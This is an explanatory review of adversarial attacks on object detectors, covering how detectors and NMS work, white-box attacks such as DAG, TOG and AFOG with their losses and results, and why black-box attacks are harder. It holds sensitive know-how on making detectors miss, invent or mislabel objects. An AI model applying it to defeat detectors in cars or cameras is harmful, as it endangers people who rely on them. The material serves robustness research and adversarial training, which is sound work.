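# Black-box adversarial attacks on object detectors and how they compare with white-box attacks

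## How object detectors work and what an attacker can see

An object detector is a program that finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "dog" and usually a confidence score. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and medical imaging systems use object detectors.

An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the detector's list of objects wrong. Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker knows about the target detector, called the victim. A white-box attack uses the victim's weights and gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the detector's error changes as each pixel changes. A black-box attack has neither, so it uses the boxes the victim returns, a substitute detector that the attacker owns, or both. How much an attacker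 loses without the victim's gradients depends a good deal on how the detector turns pixels into the list.

### From pixels to a list of boxes

The detector YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) can take a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels as input. Its backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the pixels into feature maps, which are coarse grids whose cells each hold a long list of numbers summarising the surrounding patch of the image. YOLOv3 makes its predictions on three of these grids, which have 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells for an image of this size (*YOLOv1 to YOLOv10*, 2024).

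Every cell puts out three candidate boxes. That makes 3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 candidates, whatever the image shows. With the 80 object classes of COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs, each candidate consists of 85 numbers: four for the position and size of the box, one objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object at all) and 80 class scores. The four coordinates are corrections to a template of preset size, an anchor box. If the cell sits at horizontal position $c_x$ and the anchor has width $p_w$, the box gets

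$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x, \qquad b_w = p_w e^{t_w},$$

where $t_x$ and $t_w$ are raw outputs of the network and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Height and vertical position work the same way. Up to this point each step is an ordinary differentiable calculation.

A COCO photograph holds about seven objects on average, so nearly all of the 10,647 candidates have to go. The detector drops those with low scores, but several of the survivors usually sit on the same object, each shifted a little. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. In the description by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, it handles one class at a time:

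1. Keep the box with the highest confidence, provided it exceeds a minimum score.
2. Discard every other box of that class that overlaps the kept box by more than a set limit.
3. Repeat with the boxes that remain, until none is left.

The boxes that NMS kept form the final list, and an outsider gets no trace of the ones it deleted.

Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the second box also moves down by 20 pixels, they share 6,400 pixels out of 13,600, and the IoU falls below one half, to 0.47.

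### Designs with and without NMS

YOLOv3 is a one-stage detector, which means it goes from features to labelled boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage design. Its first stage, described by Ren, He and colleagues in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), finds regions likely to contain an object but does not classify them. On a 1000 by 600 image it scores roughly 20,000 anchors for objectness, and NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 cuts the resulting proposals to about 2,000. The second stage takes the highest-scoring proposals (up to 300 in most of the paper's tests), assigns classes and corrects the boxes. NMS then runs again on the classified boxes. Winter, Martini and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (2026) that attack papers use YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN more than any other detectors.

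FCOS is an anchor-free detector, so it does not use the templates. According to *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020), it predicts class scores at each location on its feature maps, along with the distances from that location to the four sides of a box and a "centre-ness" score for how near the location is to the middle of the object. Many neighbouring locations can still produce boxes for the same object, so FCOS needs NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) gives this as its reason for designing a detector without NMS.

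DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, is instead trained to avoid duplicates. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, gave it 100 prediction slots, each of which outputs either a box and a class or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one slot, using the pairing with the best overall match, and penalises any other slot that predicts an object. (The paper calls the slots "object queries", which are unrelated to the queries an attacker sends to a victim.) Carion and colleagues also tried applying NMS to the predictions after each layer of the decoder, the part of the transformer that fills the slots. NMS helped after the first layer, where duplicates were common, but slightly lowered accuracy after the last ones, where it deleted correct boxes. DINO, a descendant of DETR, keeps the one-to-one pairing and,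 as *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021) explains, adds "no object" examples close to real objects in training, so that neighbouring slots do not detect the same object twice. Of the five detectors, only DETR and DINO work without NMS.

### How researchers score a detector

A predicted box counts as a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object's box reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. To score one class, a researcher sorts the predictions for that class by confidence and goes down the list, computing at each step precision (the share of predictions so far that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision (AP) is the mean of precision over the levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes.

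Suppose two dogs appear in the test images and the detector returns three "dog" boxes, of which the second most confident is wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector has found the first dog and 2/3 when it has found the second, so AP is about 0.83. If the wrong box had ranked last, AP would have been 1. Redmon and Farhadi complained that mAP depends only on the order of the predictions within each class. An attack that adds false boxes therefore doesn't lower mAP as long as they rank below the correct ones. An attack that halved every confidence score would not change mAP either, although a system that ignores boxes below a fixed score might lose most of its objects.

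mAP also has more than one definition. Winter and colleagues compute it at a single IoU threshold of 0.5, whereas Nguyen and colleagues define it as an average over several thresholds, as the COCO benchmark does. The same YOLOv3 scored 57.9 at threshold 0.5 but 33.0 on the COCO average, because many of its boxes are roughly in the right place but don't fit tightly.

### The attack as a search

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for the true boxes and labels, and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change the attacker adds. The attacker looks for

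$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$, the adversarial loss, is a number that falls as the detector's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget. The L-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 10/255, which Nguyen and colleagues use, lets every colour value move by up to 10 of its 255 steps. For the 416 by 416 image, $\delta$ has 519,168 entries to choose. Some attacks limit the number of changed pixels instead (the L0 norm), or the square root of the summed squared changes (L2).

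The same budget $\epsilon$ can allow different amounts of change in different papers. Winter and colleagues found that $\epsilon$ limits the total change to the image in EBAD, an attack that combines several substitute detectors, but limits only a single step of the search in CAA, an attack that exploits which objects tend to appear together. OSFD, an attack that distorts a detector's internal features, produced a largest change of 7 with $\epsilon$ set to 5. The norm is also a poor guide to what people notice. That change of 7 was the smallest in their comparison, but OSFD's images scored 0.19 on LPIPS, compared with 0.11 for EBAD's images with a budget of 10. LPIPS measures visible difference using the internal features of an image classifier.

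What the attacker wants determines the adversarial loss. A detector's training loss normally adds up errors in class, in box position and in objectness, and an attacker can turn each of these to a purpose:

- In a vanishing attack the detector misses objects that are there. The attacker pushes objectness scores down, or class confidence in detectors without an objectness score.
- In a fabrication attack the detector reports objects that do not exist. The attacker pushes the same scores up.
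- In a mislabelling attack the detector finds the object and gives it the wrong class. The attacker swaps a false label into the training loss and minimises it.
- In an untargeted attack any error will do, and the attacker simply drives the training loss up. Winter and colleagues call the outcome "random output", since some objects may vanish while others change class or appear from nowhere.

A single accuracy score mixes these outcomes, so Winter and colleagues add two others. The first is an AP that treats all classes as one, which measures whether the detector still finds objects. The second is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and names correctly. When EBAD was used to make YOLOv3 mislabel objects, the class-blind AP fell by 19.5% of its clean value and the share of correctly named objects by 51.0%, because most of the boxes were still there but had the wrong names.

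For comparing attacks across detectors, the usual figure is the relative mAP drop, the share of a detector's clean mAP that an attack removes:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{mAP under attack}}{\text{clean mAP}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ran the untargeted version of TOG, a white-box attack, on Faster R-CNN for ten steps with a budget of 10/255. The mAP fell from 58.10 to 25.80, a drop of 32.3 points, or 55.59% of the clean score. Relative drops put strong and weak detectors on one scale, but the comparison is fair only if mAP is computed the same way for each. The 58.10 is probably the mAP at a single IoU threshold of 0.5, even though the survey defines mAP differently. Carion and colleagues report 61.0 at that threshold for a comparable Faster R-CNN, and 40.2 on the COCO average.

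### Levels of access

All attackers run the same search, but they differ in how much they can find out about $L_{\text{adv}}$ while searching. An attacker who can reach the victim sends it queries, each consisting of one submitted image and the output returned for it. An attacker who has a substitute detector, called a surrogate, can compute gradients on it and hope that the resulting perturbation transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim.

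| What the attacker has | What the attacker learns | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | How the loss responds to every pixel value, and all candidate boxes before filtering | White-box |
| The loss value, or the architecture | Loss value: whether the last change helped, as one number. Architecture: which surrogate to build | Grey-box |
| Final boxes with confidence scores | Where the surviving boxes are, and whether a change made them more or less certain | Black-box, score-based |
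| Final boxes with class labels only | Whether a box has moved, disappeared, appeared or changed its label | Black-box, label-only |
| No access to the victim | Nothing about the victim; only how the surrogate reacts | Black-box, transfer only |

The amount of information an attacker gains from one of these rows to the next varies. An attacker who has YOLOv3's weights can compute 519,168 derivatives in one backward pass, one for each entry of $\delta$, while an attacker who can only query the detector gets a few boxes per query.

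An attacker who can read confidence scores can still make gradual progress. If a perturbation lowers the detector's score for a dog from 0.91 to 0.84, the attacker can keep the change and build on it. With only boxes and labels, the attacker sees "dog" in much the same place before and after the change, and cannot tell whether it helped until the box moves, disappears or gets a different label.

The grey-box row covers two different kinds of help, the victim's architecture and its loss value. Knowing the architecture saves no queries by itself, but it lets the attacker train or download a surrogate that resembles the victim. The victim returns the loss value with each query. If this is the training loss, the detector computes it over candidates that never reach the final list, so it can change while the list stays the same. Getting the loss value also requires the true labels and a victim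 set up to report its own error, and there is no reason to set up a detector behind an ordinary interface that way. Winter and colleagues class EBAD as grey-box because it reads this value, though Nguyen and colleagues list it as black-box.

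## Why detection attacks began with gradients

By 2017, researchers had spent several years attacking image classifiers, programs that give a whole image one label. They usually used gradients, changing every pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's error. The first attacks on object detectors adapted this method to programs that make thousands of decisions per image.

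### DAG: a wrong label for every box

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, started from the fact that a two-stage detector classifies each of its proposals separately. An attacker can therefore treat one image as a large set of classification problems and look for one perturbation that spoils them all. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), works on Faster R-CNN as follows:

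1. Collect the proposals that lie on real objects. A proposal qualifies if its IoU with the nearest true object exceeds 0.1 and the detector gives that object's class a confidence above 0.1.
2. Shuffle the class names at random so that no class keeps its own name. If "dog" becomes "train", every dog proposal in that image gets the wrong label "train".
3. For each proposal that the detector still classifies correctly, subtract the score of the wrong class from the score of the true class. Add up the differences.
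4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels. Scale it so that no colour value changes by more than 0.5 of its 255 steps, and change the image in the direction that lowers the sum.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no proposal has its correct label, or until 150 rounds have passed.

With $l_n$ for the true class of proposal $n$, $l'_n$ for the wrong one and $f_c$ for the raw score of class $c$, the sum is

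$$L = \sum_{n \in T} \left[ f_{l_n}(x+\delta) - f_{l'_n}(x+\delta) \right],$$

where $T$ is the set of proposals that the detector still gets right. A proposal leaves $T$ as soon as any other class overtakes the true one, so a dog may well end up as a cat when the attacker had assigned "train". The later rounds work only on the boxes that are still correct.

The main difficulty was that a perturbed image produces new proposals, which the detector may classify correctly even if the attack makes it misclassify all the old ones. Xie and colleagues got around this by raising the IoU limit for NMS in the region proposal network, the first stage of Faster R-CNN, from 0.70 to 0.90. Two proposals then had to overlap almost completely before NMS discarded one of them, and the average number of proposals per image rose from about 300 to about 3,000. With so many boxes, a new proposal is likely to lie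 within a few pixels of one that the detector already misclassifies. The attack grew stronger as they raised the limit. A black-box attacker, who can only send images to the detector, cannot change this setting.

Xie and colleagues tested four publicly available versions of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 object classes. Their perturbations lowered the mAP of one version from 69.14 to 5.92 and of another from 61.07 to 1.95. They then shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. With the shuffled perturbations, the first version's mAP was 68.68, so noise of the same strength has almost no effect.

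DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of its perturbation. In principle, 150 rounds could change a colour value by 75 steps, but the attack took an average of 41 to 47 rounds on the two detectors whose convergence the paper reports.

Two related attacks, R-AP and UEA, soon followed. R-AP uses gradients to lower the proposal network's objectness scores and shift its boxes. UEA trains a second neural network to produce the perturbation in one pass, using the DAG loss and a term that scrambles the backbone's features. DAG, R-AP and UEA all need proposals, so none of them can directly attack a one-stage detector such as YOLOv3.

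### TOG: changing the image instead of the weights

Training a detector means holding the images fixed and adjusting the weights until the loss is low. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, swapped the two roles: they held the weights fixed and adjusted the image. Every trainable detector has a training loss, so the idea applies to one-stage and two-stage designs alike. The update is

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[\, x'_t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{x'_t} L^*(x'_t, O^*)\right) \right].$$

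Here $x'_t$ is the image after $t$ updates, $O^*$ is the list of objects the loss compares the detector's output against, and $L^*$ is the chosen loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every colour value with a nonzero derivative moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ then brings any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. Chow and colleagues used ten updates with $\alpha = 0.008$ and $\epsilon = 0.031$, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, so a value that moves the same way every time reaches its limit on the fourth update.

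Three months later, the same group described four versions of the attack, which differ in the loss, the target list and the direction of the step. The table is based on *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

| Version | Loss | List of objects in the loss | The attacker drives the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Objectness, box and class | The true objects | Up |
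| Vanishing | Objectness | An empty list | Down |
| Fabrication | Objectness | An empty list | Up |
| Mislabelling | Objectness, box and class | The true objects with false labels | Down |

The vanishing version shows how the gradient reaches the candidates. When the target list is empty, the correct objectness of every candidate is zero, and YOLOv3's loss becomes, up to a constant factor,

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} \log(1 - C_i),$$

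where $C_i$ is the objectness score of candidate $i$ and $S$ is 10,647 for a 416 by 416 image. YOLOv3 gets $C_i$ by squeezing a raw output $z_i$ into the range from 0 to 1, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is simply $C_i$. A candidate that scores 0.9 therefore pulls nine times as hard as one that scores 0.1, before the signal travels back through the network to the pixels. The attack concentrates on the boxes that are most likely to survive filtering, but it also holds down the ones just below the threshold, which could otherwise take their place.

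"TOG-fabrication" refers to different attacks in two papers, so anyone comparing results should check which paper they come from. In the first report, fabrication meant increasing the full training loss, measured against the detector's own detections on the clean image. The later paper uses almost the same update for its untargeted attack, but measures the loss against the true objects, and it gives fabrication a separate loss. The vanishing attack is essentially the same in both, because the box and class terms drop out of the loss when the target list is empty.

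On PASCAL VOC, the untargeted version cut YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43 to 0.56 and that of SSD300, another one-stage detector, from 76.11 to 0.86. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 67.37 to 2.64. The same Faster R-CNN scored 3.56 under DAG, 4.78 under R-AP and 18.07 under UEA.

TOG was therefore the strongest of the four attacks in that comparison, but its changes to the images were the second most visible, after UEA's. Chow and colleagues measured structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and got 0.862 for TOG and 0.999 for DAG. DAG took about eight seconds per image and TOG less than two.

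### AFOG: learning where to put the perturbation

Both attacks date from a time when convolutional detectors dominated. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, wanted one attack that would also work on detectors such as DETR and DINO. Their Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient attack (AFOG) splits the perturbation into two maps, each with one entry per colour value:

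$$x' = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[\, x + A \odot P \,\right].$$

$P$ is the perturbation itself, which starts as random noise within the budget. $A$ is an attention map that starts at 1 everywhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The attacker first runs the detector on the clean image and treats its confident predictions as correct, so AFOG doesn't need true labels. The loss is the sum of a box term and a class term, which compare the output on the perturbed image with those predictions. In each of ten iterations, a single backward pass gives the gradients for $P$ and $A$, and the attacker updates both.

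Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Leaving the projection aside, the gradient for $A$ is $P \odot g$ and the gradient for $P$ is $A \odot g$. An entry of $A$ therefore grows where the current perturbation already pushes the loss the right way, and shrinks where it pushes the wrong way. On DETR the map settled first on the main objects and later spread to the background, in one case to the sky above a boat. Adding the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average over the same attack without it. (Anyone who implements AFOG should check the signs: the paper's equations add the gradient steps, while its pseudocode subtracts them.)

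Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detectors on COCO with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Seven of the detectors are versions of DINO with different backbones. The last column gives the mAP after AFOG-V, a version of AFOG designed to make the detector miss every object.

| Detector | Clean mAP | After AFOG | Relative drop | After AFOG-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 90.3% | 4.5 |
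| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 88.0% | 5.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.5 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 89.2% | 1.5 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 64.8% | 1.6 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 93.1% | 0.9 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 93.0% | 1.9 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 87.1% | 2.4 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 87.2% | 2.8 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 87.5% | 2.5 |
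| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 80.4% | 4.1 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 59.3% | 3.7 |

AlignDETR and DETA look fairly robust in the third column, but not in the last one. The general attack apparently used a poor loss for these two detectors, and changing the loss was enough to make the attack succeed.

On convolutional detectors, AFOG did about as well as TOG. It was slightly stronger on SSD300 and Faster R-CNN, but TOG was stronger on YOLOv3. AFOG's running time depends on the size of the detector. Ten updates took 1.45 seconds on the smaller DETR and 54 seconds on the version of DINO with EVA, which has about a billion parameters.

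### Why researchers took access for granted

The most obvious reason is that the training loss already exists. Developers need a differentiable measure of a detector's errors to train it, and an attacker can reuse that measure with a new target. Chow and colleagues describe detection attacks in general as combinations of the objectness, box and class gradients. The loss also covers candidates that never appear in the final list of detections, which is an advantage over using only the output.

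This advantage is easy to overstate, because only one of the three attacks, TOG, uses the training loss unchanged. DAG builds its own sum over selected proposals and has to alter the detector to get enough of them, and AFOG's formulas cover only the objects that the detector found in the clean image. In all three attacks, the attacker can differentiate through the detector, whichever boxes go into the loss.

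Gradient attacks also need few updates. TOG and AFOG use ten, and DAG fewer than fifty on average. An attacker who estimated the gradient by changing one colour value at a time would need more than half a million queries for a single update on a 416 by 416 image. Sensible black-box attacks avoid this, but even good ones need many more steps than gradient attacks. Yahn and colleagues report that the black-box attack GARSDC lowered DETR's mAP to 6.0 after more than 3,000 iterations, while AFOG lowered it to 4.1 after ten. The GARSDC figure comes from its own paper, which allowed a larger perturbation budget (0.05), so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

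Some gradient attacks are slower. Nguyen and colleagues cite tests by another group in which Daedalus, an attack that fills the output with false boxes, passed the image through the detector more than 600 times, while DAG and R-AP needed between 50 and 100 passes. In those tests, the three attacks took from one to more than ten minutes per image, far longer than the eight seconds that Chow and colleagues measured for DAG. Running time evidently depends a lot on the hardware and the settings.

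A third reason is that researchers had free access to detectors. Xie and colleagues attacked detectors that anyone could download, and Yahn and colleagues ran most of their detectors in an open-source framework. This link is a plausible inference, since none of these papers gives free access as its reason for using gradients.

In their first report, Chow and colleagues illustrate the threat with a camera system that runs an open-source detector such as YOLOv3 on a small computer. A white-box attack is realistic if the system uses the public weights unchanged, because an attacker can download the same file. But if the operator has retrained the detector on private images, the attacker has only a related model.

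The remaining reason is defence. A developer who wants to know how badly a detector can fail should test it against the strongest attack available. The strongest attack should also be used in adversarial training, where the detector is trained on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Developers have the weights of their own detectors, so they already have access to the gradients. This is probably the best argument for white-box research, and it would hold even if no real attacker ever obtained a victim's weights.

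One gradient attack may not be enough to test a detector's robustness. DETA keeps 25.6 mAP under the general version of AFOG but only 3.7 under the vanishing version. Using several attacks also helps in training. Winter and colleagues got the most robust detectors by training on a mix of high-perturbation attacks, some aimed at object location and others at classification. The mix worked better than any single attack.

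Because they relied on inside knowledge, many of the early attacks also worked on only one kind of detector. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) still describes existing methods as "frequently white-box and architecture specific". TOG and AFOG, however, are not architecture specific, since they work on both one-stage and two-stage detectors.

### Whose gradients?

An attacker who computes a perturbation from the gradients of a surrogate detector needs the surrogate's weights but not the victim's. Chow and colleagues did not make this distinction in their second 2020 paper, where they wrote that all adversarial attacks on deep object detectors are white-box attacks because they need the model's weights.

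The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists 23 attacks and labels each by the knowledge it requires. Based on the published descriptions, about 21 of them use gradients of some detector, though this count could be off by one or two because short descriptions don't always make the method clear.

| Label in the survey | Attacks | Source of the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| White-box only | 9 | The attacked detector |
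| White-box and grey-box | 2 | The attacked detector |
| White-box, grey-box and black-box | 5 | The attacked detector; the perturbation is then tried on others |
| Black-box only | 7 | Surrogates in four cases, the attacked detector in one, none in two |

The two attacks without gradients are Evaporate Attack, which combines a genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation (both improve a population of trial solutions by keeping and varying the best), and PRFA, which sends queries to the victim. The four surrogate attacks are RAD, ZQA, EBAD and CAA (which the survey calls CAT). R-AP is an exception because the survey labels it black-box only, yet its update differentiates through the victim's proposal network when the attacker uses it directly.

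Part of the confusion arises because Nguyen and colleagues also labelled a white-box attack as black-box if its paper showed transfer to a different detector. DAG and TOG both have both labels for this reason, although the transfer can be very weak. When Xie and colleagues applied a perturbation from one version of Faster R-CNN to R-FCN, a different two-stage detector, the mAP fell only from 76.40 to 74.01. Labels also differ between papers. Yahn and colleagues, for example, classify EBAD as white-box because it needs the victim's loss value.

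Most of these attacks rely on gradients, including some that are not white-box. Sixteen of the 23 are labeled white-box, and R-AP is also white-box by method. The other six were designed to work without the victim model's gradients, but four of them use gradients from a surrogate model.

A systematic review by Midtlid, Åsheim and Li (2022), *Understanding Black-Box Attacks Against Object Detectors from a User's Perspective*, found 29 black-box attack methods, far more than the survey's seven "black-box only" attacks, or twelve if the five with mixed labels are included. The main reason is probably that Midtlid and colleagues searched specifically for black-box attacks, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compiled a selection across all levels of access. The two may also define black-box differently, since a review that counts any attack shown to transfer will include some that began as white-box.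 The 29 methods show that black-box research was already substantial by 2022, but the review left out white-box attacks, so its total can't be used to calculate the black-box share of the field.

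## Why a detector is harder to attack than a classifier

An image classifier returns one label for the whole image, so an attacker only has to change that label. A detector returns a list of objects, which most researchers expect to be harder to corrupt. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), a study of patterns that hide people from detectors, calls this view "widely believed". White-box results give it little support, since TOG and AFOG removed nearly all the accuracy of most of the detectors they attacked. The usual explanations for why detectors are harder to attack make more sense when the attacker has no gradients, and some are much better than others.

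### Replacement boxes

Suppose a detector produces three overlapping candidate boxes, A, B and C, for the same dog. All three fit well enough to count as correct.

| Box | IoU with the dog | Score on the clean image | After an attack on A | After a further attack on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The detector returns | | A, 0.92 | B, 0.88 | C, 0.81 |

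On the clean image, NMS keeps A and discards B and C because they overlap it. The attacker finds a perturbation that lowers A's score to 0.30. B now has the highest score, so NMS keeps B, and the detector still reports a dog in the right place with a confidence of 0.88.

An attacker who relies on queries sees only one number for the whole group:

$$s_{\text{reported}} = \max(s_A, s_B, s_C).$$

Cutting A from 0.92 to 0.30 therefore looks like an improvement of only 0.04. A perturbation that cuts B and C to 0.30 but leaves A alone looks like no improvement, so the attacker would probably discard it, even though it lowers two of the three scores that have to fall. A white-box attacker sees all three scores and can lower them together. If the scores in the table are objectness scores, TOG's vanishing loss pushes them down with strengths of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81, so it attacks B and C almost as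 hard as A.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced PRFA in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, name replacement boxes as one of two main obstacles to black-box attacks on detectors. In *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) attribute the poor results of earlier attacks to these boxes. Their attack, GARSDC, adds false boxes partly to prevent replacement boxes from appearing.

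White-box attackers face the same problem, but they can respond by attacking a dense set of proposals, as DAG and the attack in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) do. Even with gradients, an attacker has to choose which boxes to attack. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), which optimises both a patch and the region it covers, rejects two common choices. Attacking only the highest-scoring box makes the search unstable, because that box keeps changing. Giving equal weight to every box labelled as the object pulls the patch towards bad positions, because most of those boxes fit the object poorly.

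The table exaggerates the problem by treating the three scores as independent. Overlapping boxes depend on largely the same image features, so a change that lowers A will usually lower B and C too. But the effect is only partial, since Xie and colleagues found that DAG worked less well with 300 proposals than with 3,000.

DETR offers a rough test because it has no NMS step that could bring back a discarded box. If NMS were the main source of difficulty, DETR should be an easy target. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to attack seven detectors on 500 COCO images, taking the gradients from the victim itself each time. DETR lost 8.01% of its mAP, the smallest drop of the seven, while a YOLOv3 with a non-standard backbone lost 43.38%. This counts against NMS as the main explanation, but not decisively, because EBAD is a mislabelling attack and AFOG removed 90% of a DETR model's mAP. DETR's slots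 also interact to avoid duplicates, so if an attack suppresses the slot that holds an object, another slot may take over. None of these papers measures how often that happens.

Replacement can also help an attacker. Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack, which raises the confidence of badly fitting boxes so that NMS deletes the good ones. In the example, a box D with an IoU of 0.45 with the dog could still overlap A, B and C by more than the NMS limit. If the attack raises D's confidence to 0.95, NMS keeps D and deletes the three correct boxes, so the attacker doesn't need to lower their scores.

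### The number of possible boxes

The other obstacle described in the PRFA paper is the number of targets. Two pixels at opposite corners define a box, so an image with $d$ pixels has $O(d^2)$ possible boxes. Liang and colleagues put the figure for classification at $O(d)$ and conclude that detectors take a lot of effort to attack.

The $O(d)$ looks like a mistake. The PRFA paper cites DAG for the difference in the number of targets, but Xie and colleagues were comparing detection with semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel. Classification has a single target, the whole image. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a review of attacks on deep learning, gives the correct number of targets for each task: one for classification, one per pixel for segmentation, and the square of the number of pixels for detection.

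On paper this correction makes the argument for detection's difficulty stronger, but real detectors don't score every possible box. An image of $w$ by $h$ pixels contains

$$\frac{w(w+1)}{2} \cdot \frac{h(h+1)}{2}$$

different rectangles, and a detector scores a tiny fixed selection of them.

| Detector and image size | Possible boxes | Boxes the detector scores |
|---|---|---|
| SSD300, 300 × 300 | 2.0 billion | 8,732 |
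| YOLOv3, 416 × 416 | 7.5 billion | 10,647 |
| Faster R-CNN, 1000 × 600 | 90 billion | About 20,000 anchors, then up to 300 proposals in most tests |

SSD300 uses six grids with four or six template boxes per cell, which gives 4 × (38² + 3² + 1²) + 6 × (19² + 10² + 5²) = 8,732 candidates. The number of candidates grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Doubling the width and height of YOLOv3's input quadruples the number of pixels, and the number of candidates also quadruples, to 42,588. Only the number of boxes a detector could in theory consider grows with the square of the number of pixels.

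Even the smaller counts overstate the work, because one perturbation changes all the candidates' scores at once. A white-box attacker gets the gradient for the whole set in one backward pass, and a query attacker tests a change against the whole set with one query.

Xie and colleagues' measurements give little support to their claim that detectors were generally harder to attack than segmentation networks, which they suggest is because detectors have more potential targets. DAG needed 41 rounds on average for a Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone, but 54 for a segmentation network with the same backbone. In the other pair, the detector took 47 rounds and the segmentation network 32, but the backbones differed. By the paper's measure of average change, the perturbations on the two VGG detectors were also only about half as large as those on the two VGG segmentation networks.

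DAG probably faced fewer targets in detection than in segmentation. It used at most about 3,000 proposals per image for detection, while for segmentation it attacked only the pixels that belonged to objects. A typical PASCAL VOC photograph has well over 100,000 pixels, so an object that fills a tenth of the picture supplies more than 10,000 targets. Having more targets did slow the attack somewhat, since DAG took more rounds to finish when looser NMS kept more proposals.

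A better version of the argument relies on redundancy. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* describes a detector's thousands of "priors", or template boxes, as an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Several candidate boxes cover each object, and a vanishing attack has to defeat all of them. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of good boxes per object multiplied by the number of objects, and it is largely the replacement problem again.

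### What the output list hides

A classifier that returns scores usually gives a probability for every class. An attacker trying to get a dog classified as a cat can see that a change helped if the score for "cat" rises from 0.02 to 0.05, even while "dog" is still far ahead. A detector typically returns only the winning class and its score for each box, so the attacker would not see that rise. For this reason, Liang and colleagues place PRFA's setting between score-based and label-only attacks.

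Detectors also drop boxes below a minimum score. With a cutoff of 0.30, a box that falls from 0.31 to 0.29 disappears, and the attacker can't tell whether its score is now 0.29 or 0.01. The difference matters if the perturbation has to survive a small change to the image, such as compression. The problem is worse for an attacker who wants to create an object. The score of a candidate box in an empty patch of sky can rise from 0.02 to 0.28 without changing the output, so the attacker can't tell that the attack is close to working.

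The attacker has to turn the detector's list of boxes into one number to minimise, and that number can jump even when the boxes barely move. Suppose two dogs stand close together in boxes of the same height, each 100 pixels wide, and the right-hand box starts 60 pixels after the left-hand one. The detector returns one box of the same size, starting 29 pixels after the left-hand dog's box. Its IoU is 0.55 with the left dog and 0.53 with the right dog, so the attacker's program matches it to the left dog and counts the right dog as missed. If the box moves two pixels to the right, the match switches. The program then records the left dog's overlap as 0 instead of 0.55, although the detector is doing just as well as before.

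The number of boxes a detector returns can also change from one query to the next. An attacker who adds up the scores of all the boxes may see the total rise because a false box has appeared, even though the scores of the correct boxes have fallen. Whether that counts as progress depends on the attacker's goal, so a query attacker has to design a loss for a detector, whereas for a classifier the score of the true class is often enough.

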